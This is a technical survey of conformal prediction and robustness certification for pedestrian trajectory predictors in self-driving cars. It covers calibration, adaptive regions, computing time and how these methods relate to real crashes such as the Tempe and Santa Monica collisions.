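With n calibration tracks and a permitted miss rate δ, the rank to use is (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. Here that is 100 × 0.95 = 95.

The proof only needs counting. If the new pedestrian's error and the 99 old ones all come from the same source, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The circle contains the pedestrian if that rank is 95 or lower, which has a probability of 95 per cent.

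The argument requires *exchangeability*, which means that every ordering of the 100 tracks is equally likely. Tracks drawn independently from one population meet this condition, but calibration tracks from a campus and a new track from a busy junction generally do not.

The developer does not need access to the network's internal values, and a poor predictor gets a larger circle. For the predictor that expects everyone to stand still, the radius would be about 6 m if people walk half a metre per step. The developer also does not need to set a perturbation radius for ordinary tracking errors, as long as the calibration tracks come from the detector and tracker that the car uses and the ground-truth positions are accurate.

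The 95 per cent is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over pedestrians. About one in ten sets of 99 tracks gives a circle whose true coverage is below 92 per cent. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) measures this effect on vehicles in nuScenes, using a prediction rule that extends each vehicle's velocity and heading for 6 seconds. With 1,000 tracks in each calibration set and a 90 per cent coverage target, only 55 per cent of the sets reached the target. Corrections that raised this share to about 90 per cent or more increased the average radius from 24.0 m to between 24.8 and 26.8 m.

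### Every time step at once

A planner needs a circle for each of the 12 future steps. If each circle misses the pedestrian 5 per cent of the time, the chance that at least one of them misses could be as high as 60 per cent. The simplest remedy, the *union bound*, divides the permitted 5 per cent equally among the steps, so each circle must contain the pedestrian with a probability of 99.58 per cent. That takes at least 239 calibration tracks. With only 99, the radius would have to be the 100th smallest of 99 errors, which does not exist, so it is set to infinity.

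Stricter targets need far more data. Even with all 1,536 pedestrians in ETH/UCY used for calibration, the union bound could not guarantee a miss rate below about 0.8 per cent over 12 steps. Guaranteeing a miss rate of 1 in 100,000 would take about 1.2 million tracks.

The union bound also makes the circles larger than necessary, because errors at successive steps tend to occur together. If someone turns unexpectedly, most of the later predictions are wrong at once. *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming* (2023) instead gives each track a single score, its largest weighted error:

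score = max(α₁ · error₁, …, α_T · error_T)

The weights α stop the last steps, where errors are largest, from determining every radius. Suppose the weights are 1 at step 1 and 1/12 at step 12, and the conformal threshold for the score is 0.15 m. The radii are then 0.15 m at step 1 and 1.8 m at step 12. With the chosen probability, the pedestrian is inside the circle at every step. An optimiser picks the weights on a separate part of the calibration data, because choosing them on the tracks used to compute the threshold would break exchangeability.

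In a test with simulated pedestrians over 20 time steps and a coverage target of 95 per cent, the single score covered 95.6 per cent of whole paths and the union bound covered 99.5 per cent. The single score's circles were considerably smaller. Choosing its weights used 50 of the 646 calibration tracks.

### Planning around the circles

*Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) describes a planner based on the union bound. At each future step, the car must stay at least a safety distance plus the conformal radius away from every predicted position. The planner finds the best controls that meet this condition, applies the first one, observes the pedestrians again and repeats. To cover several people with one radius, it uses the largest error among them as the score. If each of 20 pedestrians had a separate 95 per cent circle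 instead, on average one of them would be outside their circle.

If the planner finds a solution at every step, the car keeps its safety distance throughout with the chosen probability. Lindemann and colleagues tested the regions on three simulated pedestrians. They used 2,000 calibration tracks and aimed for regions that would contain the whole path over 2.5 seconds with 95 per cent probability. The regions did so in 498 of 500 tests. The robot took more direct routes when it updated the regions at every step than when it planned only once, at the start.

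In the driving simulator CARLA, a car crossing a junction with four pedestrians violated its safety distance in one of 100 runs. Lindemann and colleagues read this as confirming the theorem, but the experiment departed from the theorem's conditions in three ways. The regions allowed for only 30 time steps, although the runs lasted 60, because there were too few calibration tracks. For each prediction length, the planner used the smallest of the radii computed at different times. It could also relax the distance condition when no solution existed. The result is good evidence that the planner works in this simulation, but the 95 per cent guarantee does not strictly apply.

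### Regions that adjust while the robot moves

A fixed radius cannot respond if people start to behave differently. *Adaptive* conformal prediction changes the radius q after each observed error:

q ← q + γ · (miss − δ), where miss is 1 if the person was outside the circle and 0 otherwise

With δ = 0.1 and γ = 5 cm, each miss increases the circle's radius by 4.5 cm and each success reduces it by 0.5 cm, so the radius has no net change when one prediction in ten misses. The long-run miss rate therefore approaches 10 per cent even if the data are not exchangeable, provided the radius can grow as large as necessary.

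This is a weaker guarantee about the pedestrian in front of the car. A method that drew an infinite circle nine times out of ten and no circle the tenth time would satisfy it. The correction is also delayed, because the error of a 4.8-second prediction is known only 4.8 seconds later.

Large regions can also stop a robot from moving. *CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) predicted 12 steps from 8 past positions and compared several planners in simulated crowds. In one setting, an earlier adaptive planner rarely collided but never reached its goal within the time limit. It took 102 seconds per run, compared with 39 for CoCoNav. When behaviour shifted, the earlier planner's regions repeatedly became infinite.

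CoCoNav first plans a path with a penalty for entering the regions, then checks whether the path stays clear of them. If it does not, the robot tries a set of slower and braking manoeuvres. In the main comparison, with ten runs per setting, CoCoNav reached its goal in at least 80 per cent of runs and collided in at most 10 per cent. In a separate comparison of calibration methods, the robot always reached its goal with CoCoNav's calibration but collided in 20 per cent of runs. With the earlier adaptive method, it collided in 10 per cent of runs and reached its goal in only 20 per cent.

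The theorem behind CoCoNav bounds the share of time steps at which the robot comes too close to someone:

violations ≤ δ + r_T + share of steps with a missed person + share of steps without a certified action

The term r_T is roughly inversely proportional to the logarithm of the number of steps, so halving it requires about the square of that number. The last term weakens the bound in dense crowds, where the robot most often runs out of certified actions. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their calibration ignores perception errors.

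### Runners, children and new cities

Coverage can average 95 per cent and still be poor for a minority of pedestrians. If nine pedestrians in ten are walking adults and the circles cover 99 per cent of them, the circles can meet the overall target while covering only 59 per cent of the rest. If children make up 5 per cent of the pedestrians, the circles could miss every child and still meet the target.

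Nobody seems to have published coverage figures for children or runners. The closest evidence is a simulation by Li, Guo and Li (2026) in *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction*. They trained a robot among people moving at about 1 m/s, then had groups cross its path at about 1.8 m/s, a very fast walk. Ten seconds into the runs, adaptive circles meant to contain 90 per cent of people's positions a quarter of a second ahead contained only 52 per cent. A 1 m cap on the radius may explain part of the shortfall.

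Li and colleagues replaced the circles with ellipses that stretch in the direction of recent errors. At the same moment, coverage rose to 74 per cent. Across their tests with crossing and merging crowds, the average area fell from 0.89 to 0.35 m² and average coverage rose by 3 to 6 percentage points. The robot still collided in 21 per cent of runs with the fast crossing groups, compared with 2 per cent in familiar crowds.

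Calibrating each group separately would guarantee average coverage within that group. For 95 per cent coverage, this requires at least 19 tracks per group for a single step, or at least 239 for 12 steps with the union bound. The car would also have to recognise which group a person belongs to, and that may change, for example when a walking child starts to run.

A change of city may matter less than a change in how people move. In the nuScenes tests, with calibration data from Boston and test data from Singapore, the 90th-percentile error was 23.9 m in one city and 23.7 m in the other. But when the calibration data contained only vehicles driving straight and the test data only turning vehicles, coverage fell from the 90 per cent target to 67 per cent. The straight-line rule uses no map and learns nothing from a particular city, so a neural predictor could be more sensitive to a change of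 city, just as the pedestrian networks in the ACME tests were sensitive to newly recorded data.

A developer can enlarge the regions in advance to allow for such changes. One method in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* assumes that errors in the new setting may be up to η metres larger, and that a share ρ of them may be arbitrarily large. It raises the target percentile by ρ and adds η to the radius. For turning vehicles, this and similar corrections restored coverage to at least 90 per cent, but the radius grew from 20 m to between 30 and 37 m, which made the area two to three times as large.

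The correction is only valid if η and ρ are large enough, and the developer has to choose them before seeing the new setting. In the turning test, η was 5 m and ρ was 5 per cent for some methods, and η was 8 m for those without ρ. *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (2024) adds a safe fallback controller for unfamiliar situations instead of relying on the conformal regions alone.

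### Pedestrians who react to the car

Lindemann and colleagues assume that the car's actions do not change how pedestrians behave. If a pedestrian crosses in front of slow cars but waits for fast ones, tracks recorded near slow cars are not exchangeable with tracks recorded near a car that accelerates. The planner makes this worse, because a new radius changes the car's path, which can change the pedestrian's behaviour and make the radius wrong again.

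*Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) handles this by simulating people's reactions to the robot's latest plan, calibrating on the simulated tracks and then planning again. The reliability of the resulting radii depends on how closely the simulated reactions match real ones.

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, use real observations instead. The car starts with a radius known to be safe, drives the same plan repeatedly and measures the pedestrian's deviations. Before changing the plan, it adds a margin for the new reaction:

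new radius = measured radius + β · (largest change in the car's controls)

The constant β limits how far a change in the controls can move the pedestrian. If the measured radius is 0.8 m, β is 0.5 m per m/s², and the car accelerates by up to 0.4 m/s² more than before, the new radius is 1.0 m. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) extends this idea to other types of controller.

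A useful β is hard to find. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues assume that pedestrians respond gradually to the car, but a decision to cross can be abrupt. If slightly harder braking leads the woman to step off the kerb, a tiny change in the controls shifts her position 4.8 seconds later by 6 m. Any β that allows for this would make the margin enormous.

A large prediction error isn't always dangerous, either. *Learning When to Adapt* (2026) points out that a pedestrian who unexpectedly yields may leave free space for the robot. A circular prediction region would grow after this error just as it would if she had unexpectedly stepped in front of the robot.

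### Attacks on the regions

An altered track can move the prediction without changing the size of the circle. Suppose the straight-line rule has a conformal radius of 2 m at the last step, and the woman ends up 1.5 m from the prediction made from the unaltered track. Errors of 3 cm per coordinate can move the prediction by up to 1.06 m, which could put her 2.56 m from the centre of the circle and so outside it.

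Guocheng He's master's thesis at Washington University, *Robustness of Trajectory Prediction Neural Network Models* (2024), attacks trajectory predictors that use conformal regions. The attack makes the predictor output wrong paths without a hand-picked target, and the thesis reports severe consequences in driving simulations. The thesis calls this the first attack on neural networks equipped with conformal prediction, but attacks on conformal classifiers were already being studied. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) traces a defence against them to Gendler and colleagues in 2021.

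According to the thesis, the attack satisfies the assumptions of conformal prediction. If the altered tracks are exchangeable with the calibration tracks, the regions must still contain the pedestrian at the chosen rate. The harm would then have to come from the permitted misses, or from wrong predictions whose regions still contain the pedestrian but make the car brake or swerve. If someone alters tracks on the road but not in the calibration data, exchangeability fails and the coverage guarantee no longer applies.

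### How much wider robust regions become

Robustness verification can close this gap. If a verifier proves that no permitted input error can move the prediction by more than b, a circle of radius r + b around the altered prediction contains the original circle. In the example above, the radius grows from 2 m to 3.06 m. For the rule that averages the velocity over seven steps, b is only 0.19 m, but its original circle would have to be larger to allow for people who turn.

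*Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024) develops this combination for neural networks. One version applies the verifier to each new input, and the other applies it only during calibration. The second version, whose results are in the table, replaces each calibration error with the largest error that any permitted change to the input could cause. The networks used the players' starting state to predict a range for the total reward in three simulated games, with a coverage target of 90 per cent.

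| Game | Largest change per input | Ordinary coverage under attack | Robust coverage under attack | Width relative to ordinary range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary | 0.01 | 87.1% | 91.0% | 1.11 |
| Adversary | 0.04 | 74.5% | 96.6% | 1.64 |
| Spread | 0.04 | 76.8% | 97.7% | 1.72 |
| Push | 0.04 | 84.1% | 92.4% | 1.22 |

The robust ranges covered more than the target, partly because the bounds were loose and partly because the test used a simple one-step attack. These networks had only three layers, so the earlier difficulties of verifying attention and recurrent predictors remain.

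The Certified-FDE of Bahari and colleagues provides the worst-case errors that the second version needs. If the underlying boxes were valid, using the 95th smallest of 99 such values as the radius would give a robust conformal circle for their smoothed predictor. Nobody seems to have tested this. For EqMotion, Certified-FDE was on average about 0.9 m larger than the ordinary error. If the 95th percentile grew by a similar amount, an ordinary radius of 3 m would become about 4 m.

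Gendler and colleagues had combined conformal prediction with randomized smoothing more directly. They averaged each error score over many noisy copies of the input, then raised the threshold by the perturbation radius divided by the noise level. Yan and colleagues showed in 2023 that the guarantee was invalid because it ignored the sampling error in those averages. Their repair restored the guarantee, but the corrections were so large that the basic version always returned every possible label in the image tests in *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction*, which for a pedestrian would be equivalent to a region covering the whole street.

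*One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) avoids these averages. It uses a single noisy copy and bounds how far an attack can reduce the coverage itself. With noise of 0.2 m per coordinate and a permitted L2 change of 0.1 m, calibrating for 98.4 per cent on noisy tracks would leave at least 95 per cent coverage after an attack:

Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.984) − 0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.95

The predictor would run only once per track, but noise of this size would typically shift the straight-line rule's final position by 3.5 m along each axis. A pedestrian predictor would need a very effective denoiser to keep the circle small.

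A developer can also keep the ordinary regions and calculate how far their coverage could fall under attack. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) does this with networks that limit how fast the output can change with the input. On the larger networks, its bounds on the loss of coverage were less pessimistic than those from a general verifier.

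## Computing time and use on the road

Every method that establishes a guarantee by sampling has to run the predictor many times on altered copies of a track. A developer testing a predictor before release can wait hours for the result, but on the road the result has to be ready before the pedestrian's next position arrives.

### Hours of sampling, a second of fitting

TrajPAC learns the fitted function and checks the property "within seconds", so Zhang and colleagues call it highly efficient. That time excludes running the predictor on the samples, which they report separately as runs per second on a desktop PC with a gaming graphics processor (GPU). Dividing the sample sizes by these rates gives the sampling time for one track.

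| Predictor | Samples | Runs per second | Sampling time | Fitting time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | 42,000 | 52 | 13.5 minutes | 1.0 s |
| AgentFormer | 42,000 | 12–16 | 43–57 minutes | 1.1 s |
| MemoNet | 32,000 | 0.9–1.9 | 4.6–9.5 hours | 1.1 s |
| MID | 7,000 | 0.13–0.14 | 14–15 hours | 0.15 s |

Fitting takes about 1/800 of the total time for Trajectron++ and an even smaller share for the other predictors. A single run of MID takes more than seven seconds, so its prediction of the next 4.8 seconds would arrive after they had passed. Even if the same batch of samples were used for both definitions of robustness, the 15 ETH/UCY tracks would have taken about two weeks on one such computer.

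These hours of computation all take place before release, so they do not slow the car's predictions. With randomized smoothing, the car must do the extra runs for every prediction.

### From 20 runs to 10,000

Schumann and colleagues average 20 noisy runs and call the method "computationally inexpensive", though they give no run times. Bahari and colleagues use 100 runs and compute the certified box from the same runs.

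Figueiredo and colleagues separate prediction from certification. In their drone experiment, the smoothed controller combines 30 runs. For the certificate, their algorithm draws 4,000 runs to find the clusters and then 4,000 fresh ones to estimate the probabilities. The 30-run prediction also depends on those clusters, so a car that formed new ones for every track would need thousands of runs just to predict. Fixing the clusters in advance would avoid this, and the theorem requires fixed clusters anyway.

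TrajRS samples the most paths. For the optimal prediction, Zhang and colleagues draw 10,000 noisy copies of each track with 20 predicted paths per copy, or 200,000 paths. For all possible predictions, they use 1,000 copies with 1,000 paths each, or one million paths. They limited the main experiments to 500 samples per dataset because sampling takes so long, but give no run times and say only that TrajRS is competitive with methods such as TrajPAC.

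The predictors must have run much faster in these experiments than in TrajPAC's. At the TrajPAC rate, 10,000 runs of MID take about 20 hours, so 500 tracks would take more than 400 days, and these experiments covered four noise levels. The most likely explanation is *batching*, which means running many copies at once on the GPU.

TrajRS also needs computing time after sampling, because it sorts the 200,000 paths into 20 groups and represents each group by its most central path. An algorithm that compared every pair of paths would need 20 billion comparisons. For the optimal prediction, TrajRS then returns the central path closest to the ground truth. A car could not compute this output because it doesn't know in advance which path the pedestrian will take, so it would have to pass all 20 central paths to the planner.

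### How much time a car has

The papers on these guarantees do not give the update rate of a predictor in a production car. The pedestrian benchmarks have a new position every 0.4 seconds, and the vehicle tracks in Figueiredo and colleagues' experiments have one every 0.1 seconds. The longer interval can serve as a loose time limit and the shorter as a strict one, although detection, tracking and planning also need part of that time.

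When batched, the 100 runs of Bahari and colleagues meet both time limits, though only just the stricter one. On a high-end desktop GPU, one EqMotion prediction takes 0.07 seconds and the smoothed version takes 0.1 seconds. A single track leaves most of the GPU idle, so processing 99 more copies adds only 0.03 seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels about 40 cm in those extra 0.03 seconds.

The time margin shrinks once the boxes have to be statistically valid. If every further hundred copies also took 0.03 seconds, about 1,100 would fit into 0.4 seconds. The 2,000 copies that would keep corrected boxes close to their ideal size would take about 0.7 seconds. Ten pedestrians with 100 copies each would take 0.37 seconds. A predictor that outputs everyone's path together could avoid this added time per pedestrian if the car added noise to all the tracks at once and used the same 100 noisy scenes for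 everyone. The certified boxes would then be larger, as they were when Bahari and colleagues allowed errors in all tracks.

Other predictors leave more time for verification. *TrajFusionNet* (2025) predicts whether a pedestrian will cross, not where they will be, and takes 12 milliseconds on a consumer GPU, or 5 in its small version. Its successor, *TrajFusionNet+* (2026), takes 197 milliseconds, excluding detection and tracking, and spends about 165 of them computing four maps that label the parts of the camera image. A smoothed version that adds noise only to the pedestrian's track could compute these maps once and repeat only the rest of the network, because the image stays the same. The guarantee would then cover errors in the track but not in the image.

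All of these timings are rough. The two TrajFusionNet papers report 157 and 14 milliseconds for the same image-labelling network on the same model of GPU, perhaps with different settings. None of the timings was measured on a vehicle's own computer, which would also be running perception and planning.

### Faster diffusion models

Diffusion predictors are slow because they run many denoising steps. The DDIM sampling procedure needs far fewer steps with the same trained network. In *Diffusion^2* (2025), which predicts the paths of people the car has seen only briefly, DDIM cuts the time per prediction to 75 milliseconds on a data-centre GPU. An older diffusion method for the same task takes about four seconds.

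The diffusion predictor in *Control-Ready Uncertainty for Trajectory Diffusion* (Xue, Kam and colleagues, 2026) takes 12.9 milliseconds on a workstation GPU, including an estimate of the uncertainty around each path. Drawing up to 256 paths in a batch and measuring their spread took up to seven times as long, about 90 milliseconds, or roughly a third of a millisecond per path. If the same rate held for larger batches, the 7,000 samples that TrajPAC drew from MID, with 20 paths each, would take about 50 seconds instead of 14 hours.

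Smoothing a fast diffusion predictor with a hundred noisy copies could therefore fit even the strict limit on similar hardware. TrajPAC and TrajRS would still be too slow to run in the car, since 50 seconds is more than a hundred update intervals. A developer would also have to certify the fast version separately, because skipping denoising steps changes the distribution of the predicted paths.

Xue and colleagues also tested whether delay affects a robot that acts on the predictions. In a simulated corridor with nine pedestrians, larger batches gave better uncertainty estimates but did not help the robot reach its goal more often. It succeeded in 82 or 83 per cent of runs, compared with 90 per cent using a filter that extrapolates each person's velocity and 93 per cent using the fast method. Xue and colleagues attribute the lower rates to slow updates. Slow updates can explain only part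 of the difference, because the robot reached its goal in 85 per cent of runs with a single quick diffusion prediction without an uncertainty estimate, and in 86 per cent with the fast method without its final calibration.

In a test with a real robot arm and a person reaching past it, 64 was the largest number of samples that allowed a new prediction in every control cycle. Doubling the number lowered the success rate from 53 to 47 per cent, a difference of two trials out of 30. The fast method succeeded in 70 per cent of trials, but its uncertainty regions are estimates and are not guaranteed to hold if the track is altered.

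### Which guarantees a moving car can issue

Computing time is one obstacle and the ground truth is the other. Faster hardware helps only with the first.

| Method | Runs per track | Needs this person's ground truth | While driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of noisy runs, Schumann and colleagues | 20 | No | Yes, without a certificate |
| Certified box, Bahari and colleagues | 100 | No | Yes |
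| Region for each cluster, Figueiredo and colleagues | 8,000 | No | Only with a very fast predictor |
| TrajPAC, pure robustness | 7,000–42,000 | No | Too slow |
| TrajPAC, label robustness | 7,000–42,000 | Yes | Impossible |
| TrajRS, optimal prediction | 10,000 | Yes | Impossible |
| TrajRS, all possible predictions | 1,000, with 1,000 paths each | Yes | Impossible |
| Conformal circle | 1 | No, only for calibration tracks | Yes |

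Verifying pure robustness within 0.4 seconds would require both faster sampling and faster fitting. For a lone pedestrian, the minimum of about 4,300 samples would require some 10,800 predictor runs per second, about 200 times the measured rate for Trajectron++. The fitting step alone took about a second.

That leaves the certified box and the conformal circle as the guarantees a car could issue on current hardware.

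### From certified tracks to the next pedestrian

A developer could therefore certify recorded tracks before release, but each certificate covers only a small region around one track, so the result may not carry over to the road. Suppose two people walk in a straight line, one moving 50 cm between successive positions and the other 51 cm, a 2 per cent difference in speed. Over eight positions, their tracks drift apart by 7 cm. Even when the tracks are aligned as closely as possible, their ends differ by 3.5 cm, so the second track falls outside TrajPAC's 3 cm limit around the first.

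Covering all plausible tracks with such regions is infeasible. If the predictor uses only positions relative to the last one, its input has 14 coordinates. If each coordinate varies by only 60 cm, boxes 6 cm wide would have to cover ten intervals per coordinate, which requires 10¹⁴ boxes. At 13.5 minutes per box, this would take more than two billion years, even for a pedestrian without neighbours.

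Guarantees that use the ground truth would not necessarily apply to a new pedestrian with an identical past track, because the new pedestrian may wait where the recorded one crossed.

So 500 certified tracks prove nothing about track 501. They can support a statistical statement about the share of new tracks that would also pass. Zhang and colleagues report such a share for their test samples, the *certified safety rate*: the proportion with a certified radius of at least r and a prediction within the safety threshold. To extend it to new tracks, a developer can use the Clopper–Pearson bound, which Figueiredo and colleagues apply to the noisy runs of a single input. If k of n tracks pass, the lower bound on the true share is the value p that solves

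Σⱼ₌ₖⁿ C(n, j) · pʲ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ = β

The left side is the probability of at least k passes if the true share is p, and β is the accepted chance of error. With β at 1 per cent, p is 99.1 per cent for 500 passes out of 500 and about 92 per cent for 475 out of 500.

The bound assumes that the tracks are independent draws from the population the car will meet, but benchmark samples don't meet this assumption. Several may come from the same walk a few steps apart, and people in one scene walk in groups and react to each other. If the 500 samples were equivalent to 50 independent ones, 500 passes would support a bound of only 91 per cent. To judge how a predictor will perform in a new place, a developer has to count scenes instead of people. ETH/UCY has five scenes. If a predictor met some standard in all five, the lower bound on the share of places where it would do so would be 40 per cent, even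 if the scenes were a random sample of places.

The verdicts can also be wrong. At TrajPAC's significance level of 1 per cent, the share of tracks that have the certified property may be up to one percentage point below the share that passes. At TrajRS's level of 0.1 per cent, the gap may be up to 0.1 percentage points. The developer must also choose the noise level and safety threshold before looking at these tracks, because picking the best of several settings afterwards makes the bound too optimistic.

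Stricter targets require more computing time. To show with 99 per cent confidence that at least 99.9 per cent of new tracks would pass, a developer needs to test 4,603 independent tracks without a failure. On one computer, at TrajPAC's published rates, the sampling would take 43 days for Trajectron++ and more than seven years for MID. The developer has to repeat the work each time the predictor is retrained, because the certificates apply only to the old network.

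## What a verified bound adds to the safety of the car

In TrajRS, Zhang and colleagues illustrate the case for verification with two cars approaching a pedestrian who is about to cross. A disturbed track misleads one car, while a certificate keeps the other car's prediction close to her true path, "ensuring safe traffic". Getting from a certified predictor to safe traffic takes five assumptions:

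1. Wrong predictions lead the car into dangerous plans.
2. The input errors behind them lie within the permitted set.
3. The guaranteed bound is narrow enough to plan with.
4. The planner acts on the bound.
5. The car has a separate predictor to certify.

These claims need evidence from crashes, simulations and the design of the rest of the car, because a proof about the network doesn't support any of them.

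### Crashes that began with a wrong prediction

Wrong predictions have caused real collisions. In March 2023, a robotaxi in San Francisco hit the back of an articulated bus that had pulled out in front of it. According to the recall filing by its operator, Cruise, the rear section of the bus hid the front section. The software kept predicting the movement of the hidden front section and braked too late. In December 2023, Waymo cars in Phoenix twice hit a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards. Waymo (2024) traced the collisions to the mismatch between the orientations of the two trucks, which made its software mispredict the pickup's motion. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* names incorrect prediction of another vehicle's motion as the safety risk.

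Both cases concern vehicles, and in both the software misinterpreted what it had detected. Neither appears to have been caused by a position error of a few centimetres. Crash reports are a biased sample, though. When a jittery track makes a car brake with no pedestrian in its way, it usually only annoys the passenger, and no regulator publishes a report about it.

In simulation, the link between prediction accuracy and driving performance is weaker than one might expect. *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (2023) tested predictors with two planners and found no significant correlation between ADE on recorded data and driving performance. Best-of-k scoring reflected driving performance better but still left a substantial gap. *Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) combined three neural predictors, smaller versions of them and simple motion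 rules with two planners, and found that more accurate predictors did not always produce better driving. Driving performance also depended on how consistent the predictions were from one moment to the next and how well they suited the planner. The other road users in these simulations replayed recorded movements and did not react to the car.

A certificate that limits ADE therefore limits a quantity only loosely connected to safe driving. But two of these results favour verification. The car drove as well or better with some of the smaller predictors, which had up to 86 per cent fewer parameters than the full-sized ones, and a smaller network is usually easier to verify. Consistency over time is also close to what robustness provides. If the predictor measures tracks relative to the pedestrian's latest position, the successive tracks of someone walking steadily are almost identical apart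 from noise. A predictor with a small certified bound would then give similar predictions each time, so the car would have less reason to brake and release.

### A track that kept disappearing

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed how the software processed the sensor data in that time.

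| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stays in place |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays in place |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays in place |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane next to the car |
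| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stays in place, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

In the Tempe crash, the software stopped using the pedestrian's earlier positions each time it reclassified her, so its prediction repeatedly restarted from a single position. The certificates for pedestrian predictors don't cover this case, because they apply only to small displacements of the positions in a complete track of eight or nine.

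The wrong label was as harmful as the missing history. Whenever the software classified her as a vehicle for more than a moment, it assumed she was travelling along the lane, although she was walking across it. Such a predictor could easily pass a robustness test, because moving her recorded positions by 3 cm would hardly change the lane the software assigned to her, and the wrong prediction would stay about the same.

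Keeping the track might have been enough to prevent the collision. Eight positions at 0.4-second intervals span 2.8 seconds, so a track that began with the first detection would have been complete 2.8 seconds before the impact. Judging by the distances in the report, she was walking towards the car's lane at roughly 1.6 m/s, and even the straight-line rule would have predicted the crossing. Within the software's limits on braking, the car could have stopped from 44 mph (71 km/h) before reaching her if it had started braking a little over two seconds before the impact. Uber later changed the software so that an object keeps its history when its classification changes.

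By the last row of the table, the software correctly predicted that she would be in the car's path, but the car still did not brake. Uber's engineers had worried about false alarms, so the software suppressed emergency braking for one second while it checked the hazard or waited for the operator to react. After that second, the braking it was permitted to use could no longer prevent the crash. The software was not designed to brake hard just to soften an impact, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown.

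Other safeguards could have prevented the collision without a better predictor. Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking was inactive while Uber's system was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variants of the collision with this braking active, assuming perfect sensors. The car avoided the pedestrian in 17 and hit the pedestrian at less than 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three, although it started braking only 1.4 seconds before the impact. The NTSB also found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to react. The operator had been looking down for most of the last six seconds.

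### A child without a track

A certificate could have covered even less of what happened in the Santa Monica crash of 23 January 2026. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a nine-year-old girl got out of the last of five cars queuing near a school and ran into the road between that car and the large SUV in front of it. An empty Waymo car travelling the other way at 17 mph (27 km/h) braked but hit her, and she reported minor injuries. These facts are preliminary.

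In its statement in Fox News' *Autonomous Waymo vehicle strikes student near elementary school in Santa Monica, California* (2026), Waymo also says that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge from behind the SUV, and that it slowed to under 6 mph (10 km/h) before the contact. According to Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph (23 km/h).

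If the car braked at 7 m/s², slowing from 17 to 6 mph took about 0.7 seconds. At the intervals used in the pedestrian benchmarks, a predictor would have received two of her positions in that time, too few for any certificate for an eight-position track to apply. A conformal region is centred on a predicted position, so none could have been drawn until she came into view.

The car's speed before she appeared mattered more. A car's braking distance grows with the square of its speed, so the distance over which this car slowed from 17 to 6 mph would have been enough to stop it completely from

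√(17² − 6²) ≈ 15.9 mph

The estimate assumes that the car would have detected her at the same point and braked equally hard. The speed limit where she was hit was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet (12 m) earlier. To have helped here, a guarantee would have needed to limit how fast the car could pass places where a child might be hidden.

Five days after the crash, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened a preliminary evaluation that takes up the same issue. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) states that the agency will examine whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time, and whether it kept to posted speed limits. In a later request for information, NHTSA also asked Waymo for renderings of the predicted trajectories of other road users in each incident, and for the measures it uses to assess prediction performance. The public copy of Waymo's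 reply leaves the answers blank.

Neither agency appears to have published a finding on whether prediction played a part in the Santa Monica crash. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times, 9 November 2026) mentioned the inquiry without reporting an outcome, but it mainly covered a separate NHTSA query into whether a software recall had stopped Waymo's cars from illegally passing school buses.

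### Two metres beside a four-metre lane

Suppose instead that the pedestrian is in full view, her track is complete and its errors are small. For the smoothed predictors of Bahari and colleagues, the guaranteed upper bound on the final error then averages about 2 m. The through lanes at the crash site in Tempe were 13.6 feet (4.15 m) wide. A 2 m wide car centred in such a lane has just under 1.1 m of space on each side.

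If the predictor places a woman at the edge of that lane, an error of 2 m could put her 0.9 m inside the strip of road that the car will drive over. The bound rules this out only if her predicted position is at least 0.9 m back from the edge. A planner that allowed for the full error would slow down or move over for everyone it predicted to stand closer than that, which on a busy shopping street could be most of the time.

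The bound is less restrictive at earlier steps, which matter more for braking. With a half-second delay and braking at 7 m/s², a car at 50 km/h stops in about 2.5 seconds. For the straight-line rule with position errors of 3 cm, the largest shift per axis is 0.39 m at 2.4 seconds, about half its value at the last step. Published certificates for neural predictors mostly give the bound for the final step, so a developer would need the full series of boxes to judge whether they are narrow enough.

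The 2 m figure also depends on the ground truth, which isn't available to a moving car. The car has only the certified box, whose corners are about 1 m from its centre. To cover the woman's actual position as well as the predicted one, a developer would have to combine the box with a conformal region, and the result would be wider than either.

Many planners could not use such a region without changes. One of the two planners in the tests by Bouzidi and colleagues uses only the most probable path of each road user and handles uncertainty by replanning often. Adding a certificate to the prediction would not change how this planner drives.

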